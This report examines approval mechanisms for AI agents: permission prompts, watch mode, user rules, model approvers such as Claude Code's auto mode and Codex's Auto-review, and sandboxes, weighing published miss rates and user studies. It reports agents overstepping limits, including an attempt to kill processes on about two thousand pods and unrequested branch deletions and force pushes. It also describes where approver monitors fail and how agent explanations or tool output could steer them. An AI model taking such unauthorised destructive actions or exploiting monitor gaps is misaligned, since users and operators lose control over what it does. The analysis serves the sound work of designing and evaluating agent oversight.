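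The other case was a near miss at Anthropic, where Claude Code runs in auto mode by default. During a long session, the agent tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs programs. It had also queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. The model approver flagged the commands before they ran.

Anthropic published this account in August 2026 to promote auto mode. The account does not say how the agent came to propose the commands or whether anyone was watching. In bypass mode, the commands would probably have run immediately. In Manual mode, the result would have depended on a person noticing the danger partway through a long session, after answering many other prompts. Once the first commands were running, an interruption could at best have saved whatever they had not yet reached.

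## Approval in agents that use browsers, email and other everyday software

A developer whose agent deletes the wrong file can often recover it from Git, but most everyday software keeps no comparable history. A shop may accept a return, but nobody can take back an email once the recipient has read it. Coding agents also do much of their work in a folder that a sandbox can enclose, while an agent in a browser changes things on other companies' servers, and may do so through accounts the user is already signed in to. According to OpenAI's *Computer Use*, websites may treat the agent's clicks as the user's own.

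Before releasing Operator, a web-browsing agent, in January 2025, OpenAI tested the model without safeguards on 100 tasks of the kind it expected from users. The *Operator System Card* (2025) lists 13 errors that caused some nuisance, eight of which a user could have reversed within minutes. The other five were harder to undo or possibly severe: an email to the wrong recipient, a wrong item in a food order, a misdated reminder to take medication, and two bulk removals of email labels.

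Operator's model is long obsolete, so that error rate is a poor guide to today's agents. But the medication reminder illustrates a lasting problem. It looks correct unless someone checks the date, and a prompt for permission to save a reminder, with no date shown, would not have revealed the mistake.

Tool names can also be hard for users to interpret. Many agents reach email, calendars and shops through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for services to offer tools to an agent. Each tool's developer chooses its name and description, and no central authority checks them against what the tool does. According to OpenAI, Codex always asks for approval before it calls a tool that is labelled destructive, but this depends on the developer labelling the tool honestly and correctly.

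In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan had a model read each tool's name, description and expected inputs, then label the tool with consequences that ordinary people recognise, such as spending or deleting. On 100 tools the model had not seen, some of them deliberately ambiguous, its main label matched the human consensus for 90%, but its full set of labels matched for only 69%. When Yan used the labels to simulate rules that forbade one kind of action, 14% of the tools that should have been blocked got through. The labels also describe a tool in general, so "send email" gets the same label whether the message goes to a spouse or to a whole company.

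### Asking, handing over and watching

A click is harder to check against rules than a shell command, because the same click can open a photo or place an order. OpenAI therefore trained Operator's model to ask before finalising a significant action, such as submitting an order or sending an email, according to *Introducing Operator*. The model also handed control to the user when a site required a password or payment details, and it refused some tasks, including bank transfers.

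On 607 test tasks, the model asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that called for it. OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%. Because the two figures are so close, OpenAI seems to have assumed that users refuse nearly every mistake they see. There is some reason to doubt this, since the testers who reviewed coding commands approved 86% of the dangerous ones.

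OpenAI added a "watch mode" to Operator for email services and other sensitive sites. Operator paused when the user became inactive or left the page, and the user could resume the task after coming back. Unlike a permission prompt, watch mode stopped the agent because the user was away. Operator couldn't work through an inbox unattended, so users had no reason to leave while it was working.

However, users had to sit through the task, which removed much of the benefit of delegating it. Futurism quoted an early user who found Operator "simply too slow" and complained that it didn't ask for help when it clearly needed it. Users who stay at the screen may still not pay attention. In October 2025, a critic of OpenAI's Atlas browser, quoted by Fortune (2025), objected that its main defence seemed to be relying on users to watch the agent carefully at all times.

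OpenAI has since built more products that work unattended. ChatGPT agent, which absorbed Operator in July 2025, kept watch mode, but OpenAI has withdrawn the agent too, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*. For browser tasks, OpenAI now points users to a cloud browser that keeps working after they leave the conversation. But at launch the browser opens only public pages, and the task stops if a site requires a sign-in or payment, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*.

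ChatGPT should still ask before it does anything in the cloud browser that is hard to undo or creates a real-world commitment. If the user has left, the task sits idle. OpenAI lists a known issue on iPhones and iPads in which a task may appear paused even after the user has approved the action.

As of June 2026, the agent in Atlas still paused on sites such as banks to make sure the user was watching, according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas*. But a month earlier, OpenAI had announced that Codex could operate a Mac's apps with the screen off and locked, as MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* (2026) reports.

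Codex asks for permission before it uses each new app, and the user can choose "Always allow" to stop further requests. That permission applies to the whole app, so allowing a mail program lets Codex both read a newsletter and write to a client, although it may ask again before sensitive or disruptive actions. OpenAI advises users to stay present when a task involves payments, passwords or account settings. Operator's watch mode required users to be present on certain sites.

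Employers can set stricter limits. According to OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace*, administrators can make website approvals expire after one request or one conversation, and stop employees from saving permanent ones. They can also stop employees from turning on locked use, but this doesn't turn it off for anyone who has already turned it on.

ChatGPT users can set permissions for connected apps, such as email, by the kind of action. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four levels: always ask, allow reading, allow low-risk actions, and allow everything. Sending a message, deleting a record or making a purchase may need extra review. The standard account-wide menu leaves out "allow everything", which may be available only for an individual app or account. As with coding agents, the permission prompt can include an option to loosen the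 setting.

### A simulated day with an assistant

Standing rules of this kind should spare users some prompts while leaving the important choices to them. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 US residents who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a scripted assistant through a day of 18 actions, from sorting an inbox to getting to the airport. The day's stated goals required 11 of these actions, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

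Everyone saw the same plain-language descriptions, including the recipient, amount or data involved, but the three groups made their decisions differently:

- Per-action approval: participants allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- Model review: a model had judged the actions in advance. It let eight run and sent ten to the participant, including all seven overreach actions.
- Standing rules: participants first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five actions outside these categories, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, ran automatically.

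| | Per-action approval | Model review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Time spent, including any rule setup | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjusting for the action and the order of events, Yan found that people with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), which let through about 1.4 more unrequested actions per person. The gap between standing rules and model review was 14.5 points, but it was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. In all three groups, most required actions went ahead and participants felt similarly in control.

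Yan assigned the first participants at random, then recruited more people for the rules group alone because it was too small. These late additions don't explain the result, because the gap between standing rules and per-action approval was 25.0 points among the 94 people originally assigned at random, though only 16 of them had standing rules.

The rules saved little time, because writing them took about 31 seconds. The 13-second difference in the table could easily be due to chance. Someone who reused the rules on a similar day might save about 45 seconds compared with approving everything.

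### Why fewer prompts did not lead to better decisions

Participants put off most decisions, choosing "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The 35 people in this group faced 245 overreach actions. "Ask" rules sent 199 of these to a prompt, where participants approved 133. "Never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 run, so 148 overreach actions went ahead in total.

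Choosing "ask" was sensible for people who didn't know what the assistant would need to do that day. A rule against deleting anything would have blocked the removal of a duplicate itinerary, which the task required, while a rule allowing all deletions would have let the assistant delete an old timesheet. Both actions involving private information turned out to be overreach, so "never" would have blocked nothing the task required, but 23 of the 35 people still chose "ask".

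Still, choosing "ask" can't by itself explain why the standing-rules group did worse. People in the other two groups also decided on every overreach action at a prompt, but they approved 40.3% of those prompts under per-action approval and 46.1% under model review, compared with 66.8% under standing rules.

Some of that difference comes from who saw the prompts. People who had chosen "never" for a category saw no prompts for it, so those who did were probably more permissive. But even with the automatic outcomes included, 60.4% of all overreach went ahead in the rules group, about 20 points more than under per-action approval.

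Writing rules may have made people feel protected and so take less care afterwards, which would be a form of risk compensation. Or a request may have felt more legitimate because their own rule had called for it. Yan's experiment cannot show which explanation is right, because the designs also differed in when people made decisions, how many actions each decision covered, and which routine actions people saw.

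The model-review group is better evidence of what removing routine prompts does. Its members saw the same seven overreach prompts as the per-action group, but only three routine ones instead of 11. They spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with 8 in the per-action group, perhaps partly because overreach takes longer to judge. They refused slightly less overreach than the per-action group, though they should have refused more if routine prompts had been wearing down people's attention.

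A day of 18 actions may be too short for fatigue to matter much. Showing fewer prompts also doesn't add information to the ones that remain. The prompt "Add $12 travel insurance to your trip" is accurate but omits that nobody asked for the insurance. The participant has to remember the original request and compare it with the action to notice that, however many other prompts there are.

### Preference or inattention

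Participants in the per-action group approved about 94% of the required actions and 40% of the overreach, and their answers varied widely from one overreach action to another. If they had clicked "Allow" without reading, they would have approved every action at about the same rate.

| Overreach action | Approved under per-action approval | Approved under model review | Approved when an "ask" rule produced a prompt |
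|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

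Yan counts a call to the airport as overreach because the task didn't ask for it, regardless of whether the participant wanted it. Many people probably thought the call was a good idea. This is a fair way to test whether an agent stays within its instructions, but it can count a participant's deliberate approval as a failure if used to test whether people got what they wanted.

People often work out what they want only when they see a proposal. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) found that users often didn't mention preferences in their instructions, such as which brand of toothpaste to buy, until they saw the agent doing something they didn't want. A traveller may not think of insurance until the assistant suggests it.

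But preference probably doesn't explain every approval. Before the simulated day, participants said which things an assistant should do automatically, ask about first, or never do. In the rules group, 56 overreach prompts concerned something the participant had said the assistant should never do. Participants approved 24 of them, and 17 of the 35 people approved at least one. The details may have changed their minds, or they may have given in to a request that was already in front of them.

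Approving also had no real consequences for them, since no money left anyone's account and no friend saw the public post. If the consequences were real, people might refuse more often, but they would also be making these decisions while doing other things.

### Stopping only when the user is likely to step in

Guo and colleagues tried to reduce the burden of supervision by predicting when a user would intervene. They began with 20 people using CowPilot, a web agent that highlights each proposed action so the user can let it proceed, pause it or take over. Each person completed ten set tasks, such as comparing used cars, and ten of their own choosing.

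| Average time per task | Agent acting | Person acting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set tasks | 93.1 seconds | 23.9 seconds | 117.0 seconds |
| Users' own tasks | 71.7 seconds | 13.8 seconds | 85.5 seconds |

Users acted for only a small part of the time but had to keep watching for the rest. When the researchers asked whether users had finished faster than they would have without the agent, the average answer was 4.05 on a seven-point scale, almost exactly neutral.

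The researchers then trained models on these records and built PlowPilot, which works like CowPilot but prompts the user only when a model predicts that they are likely to step in. Four of the original users and 12 new ones tried it. On average, they rated it 5.25 for speed and 5.75 for not interrupting them unnecessarily. Across six questions about control, effort and usefulness, ratings were 36.8% better on average than for CowPilot.

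These ratings measure how fast the work felt rather than how long it took. The groups were also small, and the researchers did not assign people to the two versions at random. The 12 newcomers had never used CowPilot, and the four who accepted a second invitation may have liked the agent more than the 16 who did not.

The predictions' accuracy also raises a safety concern. On recorded sessions, the researchers' two general models each asked for help at only about 22% of the steps where a person had intervened, and about half of their requests came at steps where nobody had. PlowPilot used versions adjusted to different styles of supervision, so its rate may have been different. But users may have enjoyed having fewer interruptions partly because the agent failed to stop when they would have wanted it to.

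A missed stop would do little harm in many of these tasks, since about 58% of the tasks users chose for themselves involved looking up information. For payments or messages, a model that missed nearly four in five interventions would be a poor substitute for a fixed confirmation step. Some of the original users never intervened, so their records contained no examples of when a model should stop for them.

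## Handing approval to a second model

PlowPilot's models predicted when a user was likely to step in, but a model approver in a coding agent has to judge whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. The best documented example is Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic built to replace bypass mode without bringing back the interruptions.

Anthropic's internal incident log records a case in which a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the remote branches, matched some of them against a pattern and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic uses the case to illustrate what auto mode should block.

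### One command through auto mode

The harness lets the agent read files, search them and list branches without review, because these actions don't change anything. It also allows most edits inside the project, because the user can inspect them through version control. Narrow allow rules, such as one for running tests, still apply.

Deleting the branches does change something, so the harness sends that command to the approver. The approver first gives a quick yes or no without reasoning, under instructions to err on the side of blocking. Most actions pass at this point. If it flags one, the same model takes the same input again and reasons before deciding. Reasoning only about flagged actions saves compute.

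According to Anthropic's documentation, the approver receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls except simple lookups, and CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the agent. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations because they might lead the approver to make a bad decision, for instance if the agent claimed that the user had implicitly agreed. It also withholds tool output so that text in a file or web page can't steer the approver.

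Anthropic tried other combinations of inputs. The approver did worse on a test of overreach when its input included the explanations and tool output. It missed the fewest dangerous actions when given only tool calls, but it then blocked things users had plainly asked for.

Without tool output, the approver doesn't receive the list of branches the agent found, so it can't check whether the names in the command came from that list or the agent made them up. Anthropic accepted this limitation in March 2026 and has since given the approver some of the missing information. Before a command that would discard uncommitted work, the harness now runs `git status` itself and reports to the approver whether any exists. Anthropic has also added a check on whether a push would go to a public, private or trusted destination.

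### What counts as permission

The approver is instructed to treat an action as authorised only if the user's own messages establish that it is. Anything the agent chose for itself is unauthorised until the user approves it. "Clean up my branches" therefore states a goal but doesn't authorise a batch deletion, and "can we fix this?" is a question, not an order. In the branch case, the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local copies.

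The approver also has to judge what a command does, however the agent words it. If the agent writes and then runs a Python script that deletes the branches, the approver can read the script in the earlier tool call.

A user can clear many blocks by replying, but the reply has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous. For example, a force push overwrites the shared history of a branch, and according to Anthropic, "you can force-push" is not enough to permit one unless the user also names the branch. One approval normally covers one action. Auto mode should refuse some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, whatever the user says.

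Users can forbid things in the same way, for example by writing "don't push". The approver finds the ban by rereading the conversation at every check, so the ban stops applying if the harness drops that message when it shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a firm guarantee.

*Ajar* (2026), which compares several permission systems, provides some outside evidence of how much the user's instructions affect auto mode's verdicts. The researchers wanted Claude Code to propose particular tool calls so that they could record those verdicts. When they put the instruction in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call. To get verdicts based on the calls themselves, they had to move the instruction to the system prompt, the background instructions that an agent receives before the conversation.

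### After a refusal

The agent receives the refusal as the result of its tool call, along with an instruction to find a safer approach and not work around the block. In the branch case, it could delete only the merged local branches and mention the others in its report. The agent doesn't sit idle, because no one has to answer a prompt.

If the approver blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in total, the harness returns to permission prompts. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. The user can also open a list of recently blocked actions and approve one for a retry.

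In March, a scripted run with nobody to ask ended when it reached either limit. Anthropic has since changed this, and such a run now continues without the blocked action. The harness also denies an action if the approver returns no verdict, so a technical fault blocks the command.

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about customers, describes a different arrangement that Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, was building before auto mode existed. A small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person through Slack. This design keeps a person deciding on the sensitive actions, but the agent waits whenever nobody is reading Slack.

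### How often the approver was wrong

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions an approver blocks, and the false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through. Anthropic published both rates in March, for the fast filter alone and for the two stages together.

| Test set | Error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
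| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage examines only the actions that the filter has flagged, so it can release those but can't catch any that the filter passed. Based on these figures, it released about 95% of the harmless actions that the filter had stopped and about 11% of the overeager ones. Anthropic gave up some safety for far fewer false alarms. With the filter alone, a session of 100 ordinary actions would have eight or nine wrongful blocks. With both stages, only about one such session in three would have any.

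The 17% is nine of the 52 actions, so the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. The sample includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, so it omits overreach that nobody noticed. If unnoticed cases are also harder for a model to recognise, the true rate is higher.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the approver identified the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR", the approver treated that as permission for a force push. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions, but the drawbacks of every version it tried outweighed the benefits.

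A low false-positive rate can still produce mostly false alarms if danger is rare. If one action in a thousand is harmful, as in the earlier cost model, then among 10,000 actions the approver would stop about eight of the ten harmful ones and block about 40 harmless ones. Five in six of its blocks would be mistakes. Gusto found a denial in about 10% of its sessions, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the approver is effective. But at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, sessions of about 26 actions would produce that figure even if every action were harmless.

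In the same cost model, an approver that catches 83% of harmful actions is worth $1.66 per action. Prompts are worth $1.80 with a careful reader and $0.27 with a reflexive one, and in both cases the agent has to wait. This strongly favors the approver, provided the 83% holds outside Anthropic and for other kinds of work.

Retries weaken the protection somewhat. If an agent tried three different routes to the same harmful result, and the approver had an independent 17% chance of missing each, at least one would get through about 43% of the time. The approver's decisions are probably not independent, though, because the same misreading of the user's consent would affect all three.

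### Flagged sessions under manual approval and auto mode

For its August case, Anthropic looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had opted in to data analysis. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on two scales. The first measured harm, from overwriting a scratch file (0) through deleting rows in a live database (7) to irreversible, company-wide damage (10). The second measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

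Harm with a severity of 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4% under auto mode. Auto mode also had a lower rate at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not say what share of all sessions it flagged in each mode. If it flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often, serious harm would have been equally common in both modes overall. Anthropic also gives no session counts, so readers can't work out how much of the gap might be chance.

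Auto mode was also still optional in those months, so the people who turned it on may have had different projects, habits or employers from those who kept their prompts. The direction of this bias is unclear. Auto mode sessions may have run longer, which would give the agent more chances to do damage and make the lower rate more impressive.

Manual mode also still applies the broad allow rules that many users had saved, so a person may not have seen the harmful action. Part of the gap may therefore reflect the difference between having an approver and having no check at all.

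The grading could favour auto mode too. The approver's typical error is to infer consent that the user did not give. If the grading model made the same error, it would record the resulting damage as requested by the user, and the session would not be counted in the 2.4%. Human graders who did not know which mode each session used could have checked for this, but Anthropic does not report using any.

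### From optional preview to default

Auto mode began in March 2026 as a research preview that users had to enable. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026) reports that the mode was at first available only on Team plans and required an administrator's approval. By the summer, "almost every single person" at Anthropic used it, according to staff Willison interviewed at a conference.

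On 7 August, Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. People who had chosen another default might see one prompt asking whether to switch. Anthropic also stopped charging for the approver's use of the model on those plans. Enterprise customers and people using Claude through cloud providers still had to opt in.

Anthropic added a note on 22 October saying auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the same three plans. It promised to email Enterprise administrators before the default changed in their organisations.

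According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode has also been the default in Claude Code for Enterprise users and those on cloud providers since version 2.1.283. Claude Code still starts in Manual mode for organisations using Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US law on health data. Administrators at other organisations can choose a different default or turn auto mode off.

### Careful reviewers and average users

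The product's intended users changed along with the default. In March, Anthropic recommended auto mode to people who were already skipping permission checks, and for tasks where careful approval wasn't worth the effort, but warned that it was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". Its product announcement that month, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, also advised people to keep using it in isolated environments.

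By August, Anthropic was comparing auto mode with an average user clicking through prompts. It cited the flagged sessions and the experiment in which paid testers missed most of the dangerous commands. The announcement no longer advises isolation but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

The two positions are compatible, since an approver can be better than the average user and still worse than a careful one. But a default also applies to careful users. Someone who read every prompt and never opened the settings stopped seeing most of those prompts after an update and a notice. The August announcement also gives no figure for real overreach newer than the 17% from March.

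Some customers do switch back for sensitive work. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, told Vorwerck that he leaves auto mode and checks each call by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. Zhou goes back to approving actions himself when Claude reviews a colleague's code for him. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic selected these experienced engineers for a promotional article, so their examples show that the advice is workable but aren't evidence that most people follow it.

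### Codex's Auto-review

OpenAI released its own model approver in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) presents it as an alternative to both frequent prompts and full access. The approver, itself a Codex agent, examines only requests to go beyond the sandbox.

OpenAI illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from its internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have made the agent stop and wait for a person's approval, but Auto-review approved 713. After the seven refusals, the agent found a safer alternative four times and stopped to ask the user three times. The drop from 720 stops to three is a 240-fold reduction, close to the "roughly 200x" that OpenAI claims.

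| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What the approver examines | Most actions other than reads and project edits | Requests to cross the sandbox boundary |
| Agent's explanations and tool output | Withheld | Included, except hidden reasoning |
| Actions blocked in ordinary use | 0.4% of tool calls | 0.9% of requests, 0.07% of all actions |
| Overreach missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |
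| Limit on refusals | Three in a row or 20 in total | Three in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |
| What happens at the limit | Permission prompts return | The harness ends the agent's turn |

The two miss rates come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the products. OpenAI generated its test cases because its traffic contained too few dangerous ones. The usability figures were also measured differently, since OpenAI compared its approver's decisions with requests that users had approved. If some of those users clicked without reading, the approver was probably right to refuse a few of the requests.

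OpenAI gives its approver the agent's visible messages and the tool output that Anthropic withholds. In the branch case, Auto-review could check the names in the command against the list the agent had found. It can also run read-only checks, though OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, says it rarely does. But the approver also reads the agent's own account of why the action is fine, and Anthropic found that such material made its approver worse at catching overreach. OpenAI does not report a similar comparison.

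After Auto-review refuses an action, the user can approve that exact action for one retry. The retry still goes through Auto-review, which can refuse it again if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of block.

Auto-review does not protect against damage inside the sandbox, such as the loss of uncommitted work in the project. Trębacz and colleagues also say that it does not guarantee security and should not serve as a defence against a model that hides its intentions. In reports of real damage, the effects of the sandbox and the approver are hard to separate. When OpenAI investigated cases in which GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files, it most often found that full access was on and that neither a sandbox nor Auto-review was in use, according to a statement by OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux that Willison (2026) reproduced.

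### Ambiguous requests

Independent researchers first tested auto mode within weeks of its release. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced AmPermBench, a set of 128 prompts about DevOps, the work of deploying and running software. Each prompt makes the user's goal clear but leaves open which resources the agent may touch, how far the effects may spread or how risky the action is. "Clean up the old branches" would be a prompt of this kind.

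Auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped, according to Machine Heart's article on the study, *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* Anthropic's earlier figure was 17%. In the cost model, a 19% catch rate is worth $0.38 per action, not much more than a reflexive reader's $0.27.

Many of the risky changes never reached the approver because the agent made them by editing project files. Anthropic lets those edits through because it assumes people can review them later. That is reasonable for source code, but in DevOps work a project file may hold the settings or records of a running system, and another program may act on an edit before anyone reads it.

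The 81% and 17% figures could both be right, because they come from different samples. Ji and colleagues deliberately chose requests where consent is unclear, which is the approver's known weakness, while Anthropic collected whatever its employees had run into. Real users write both kinds of request, and nobody has published how common the ambiguous ones are. Ji and colleagues also tested an early version of the approver, before Anthropic added the checks on git status and push destinations.

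Auto mode stopped most attacks but not all in adversarial tests that Anthropic commissioned from outside firms. In OpenAI's own tests, Auto-review wrongly approved some commands.

### Running the command before approving it

An approver that reads only a command's text can miss what the command does, just as an allow rule can. For example, `make clean` runs whatever the project's Makefile lists under "clean", which might delete temporary files in one project and source code in another.

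*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an approver called Caper. Caper takes a snapshot of the container the agent works in, runs the command there with the network off, and condenses what happened into a short report of changed files, attempted connections, output and any credentials the command read. A model then compares the report with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result; otherwise, it restores the snapshot and gives the agent a reason.

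The researchers tested Caper on two sets of tasks. SABER contains 682 development requests in which an obvious way of doing the job causes harm. YoloFS-Ext, which they built from tasks by Zhong and colleagues, contains 102 requests to run a project tool that also deletes or overwrites an unrelated file. Each of these is paired with a safe version that has the same request and command but a harmless tool.

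| Approval system | SABER tasks ending in harm | Dangerous YoloFS-Ext tasks ending in harm | Safe twins wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | Not applicable |
| Auto mode, with a substitute model | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper in the researchers' harness | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Auto mode blocked the harmful command in 3.9% of the dangerous YoloFS-Ext tasks and the matching harmless command in 3.9% of the harmless twin tasks, so it did not distinguish between the two on this test.

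In tests by Wu, Chen and colleagues, Caper's model reduced both harm and false blocks only when it was given the commands' observed effects. Harm fell to 7.8%, and the model blocked 1.0% of the safe twins. When it had the full conversation but no report of those effects, harm fell to 17.6%, but it blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. Having the model predict each command's effects from the files it could read cut harm to 3.9% but left false blocks at 61.8%.

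The result is weaker evidence about Anthropic's product than the table might suggest, because the researchers ran auto mode's rules and prompts on a small OpenAI model instead of Anthropic's own and used a third company's model as the agent. The fairest comparison is between the two middle rows, which both use Claude Code with the same agent and approving model. The gap between them is very large on YoloFS-Ext. On SABER, the confidence intervals overlap slightly (12.2% to 18.0% for auto mode, 7.8% to 12.7% for Caper), and each system ran each task only once.

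The researchers also built YoloFS-Ext around the weakness that Caper addresses, and they revised SABER's scoring to remove false positives. Caper had the lowest rate of harm under the original scoring too.

Speed is not a serious obstacle, since Caper's model took a median of 3.2 seconds per decision and the sandbox added about half a second to an allowed command. The larger limit is that a snapshot can restore local files but can't take back a message or restore a branch on someone else's server. With the network off, the command to delete the remote branches would fail during the trial run. The report would show an attempted connection, and the model would still have to decide from the wording of the request whether the developer wanted those branches deleted.

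### Whether users stop watching

Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. This is the main attraction for users, and it may also change how they supervise. Zhou usually opens three or four sessions in auto mode and checks in when he needs to. He once started an agent at 10 p.m. that ran until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. Magnussen said Garner's employees no longer have to monitor their agents for hours.

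A second model is partly meant to let people watch less, but that becomes a failure if they also stop noticing the actions it wrongly allows. No published study appears to have measured whether this happens. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* cites Anthropic's February research on how people supervise agents, in which experienced users interrupted more often. But that research came out a month before auto mode.

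The closest evidence is Yan's simulated day, in which people who received only the prompts a model selected refused slightly less overreach than people who saw every action. Those participants still made the final decision each time. Under auto mode, an action the model misses produces no prompt, so the user can catch it only by watching the session or inspecting the result.

Users could pay either more or less attention to the few prompts that remain. Research on habituation suggests that a rare prompt should attract more attention than the fiftieth in a row. But the prompt appears after a series of blocks, and if most blocks are false alarms, users will learn to expect another false alarm. They may also assume that anything truly dangerous would never have reached them.

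Users could become somewhat less attentive without increasing the total harm. In the tester experiment, the approver let through 11% of the dangerous commands and people let through 86%. If those rates held in real work, users would have to face almost eight times as many dangerous commands before the total harm returned to its old level. Someone running four agents overnight might face that many, particularly with ambiguous requests, on which the approver does much worse. For a careful reviewer, who already catches more of the dangerous commands, a much smaller increase would cancel the benefit.

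A company could measure the effect by randomly assigning users to auto mode or manual approval for several weeks of work they care about. It could then place a harmless but clearly unrequested change in the results of some sessions and record who noticed it and how soon. The tester experiment measured only whether people refused a command at a prompt, a task that auto mode mostly removes.

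## Reducing prompts with sandboxes, undo and clearer requests

Model approvers still have to judge each action, and they sometimes judge wrongly. Agent makers can also reduce the number of actions that need judging. They can limit what the agent's commands can reach, make the effects reversible so that a person can decide afterwards whether to keep them, or ask less often and put better information in each request.

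### How many prompts a sandbox removes

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's own use of Claude Code. A sandboxed shell command and any program it starts can change files only in the working directory. Their network traffic goes through a relay outside the sandbox, which connects to approved addresses and prompts the user about new ones. The sandbox needs both limits because a command with free network access could send out any file it can read, and one with free access to files could tamper with the sandbox.

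The 84% reduction is measured against a strict baseline. In October 2025, Claude Code required approval for most edits and commands, so there were many routine prompts to remove. Anthropic does not say how many users or sessions the figure is based on.

Other makers use different measures. Haugland (2026), in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, reports that sandboxed Cursor agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. The two groups may have been doing different work, however, and only a third of requests on supported platforms ran in the sandbox at the time. In OpenAI's illustrative count of 10,000 Codex actions, 93% stayed inside the sandbox, but that figure doesn't measure how much the sandbox reduced prompts, since some of those actions would never have needed a prompt.

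A sandbox that removes 84% of prompts can cut waiting by a smaller share, because any remaining prompt stops the job until someone answers it. If a job would normally trigger ten prompts and the sandbox has an independent 84% chance of removing each, the job would still stop at least once 83% of the time. A developer who leaves for lunch would usually come back to a stalled agent, though it would probably have got further than without the sandbox.

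The prompts that remain should be more valuable on average. In the earlier cost model, 95 of every 100 prompts were harmless and the other five each had a 1-in-50 chance of harm. If a sandbox removed 84 of the harmless ones, the average remaining prompt would be worth $1.70 even to a reflexive reader, compared with its cost of $0.67. This assumes the sandbox never lets a risky action run without a prompt.

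It also assumes that people read the remaining prompts as carefully as before, but many developers told Salerno and colleagues that they grant requests more readily in a controlled environment. Prompts at the edge of a sandbox are requests to leave it, so the extra confidence is least justified there.

### When the boundary blocks ordinary work

Developers still get prompts if a sandbox is too strict. According to Haugland, many terminal commands need unexpected privileges, even for basic tests or builds. When the sandbox blocks one, the harness often asks the developer whether to rerun it outside the sandbox. Zhong and colleagues found that unsuitable sandbox restrictions were one of the causes in 41 of their 290 reports of misuse. Some sandboxes had blocked test suites, builds or access to graphics processors, while others had allowed too much.

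Cursor's agents at first tended to retry a blocked command without changing anything. Cursor then changed the harness to show agents which limit caused the failure and, in some cases, recommend requesting wider access. Agents recovered much better after that, but a request for wider access turns a failed command into a permission prompt.

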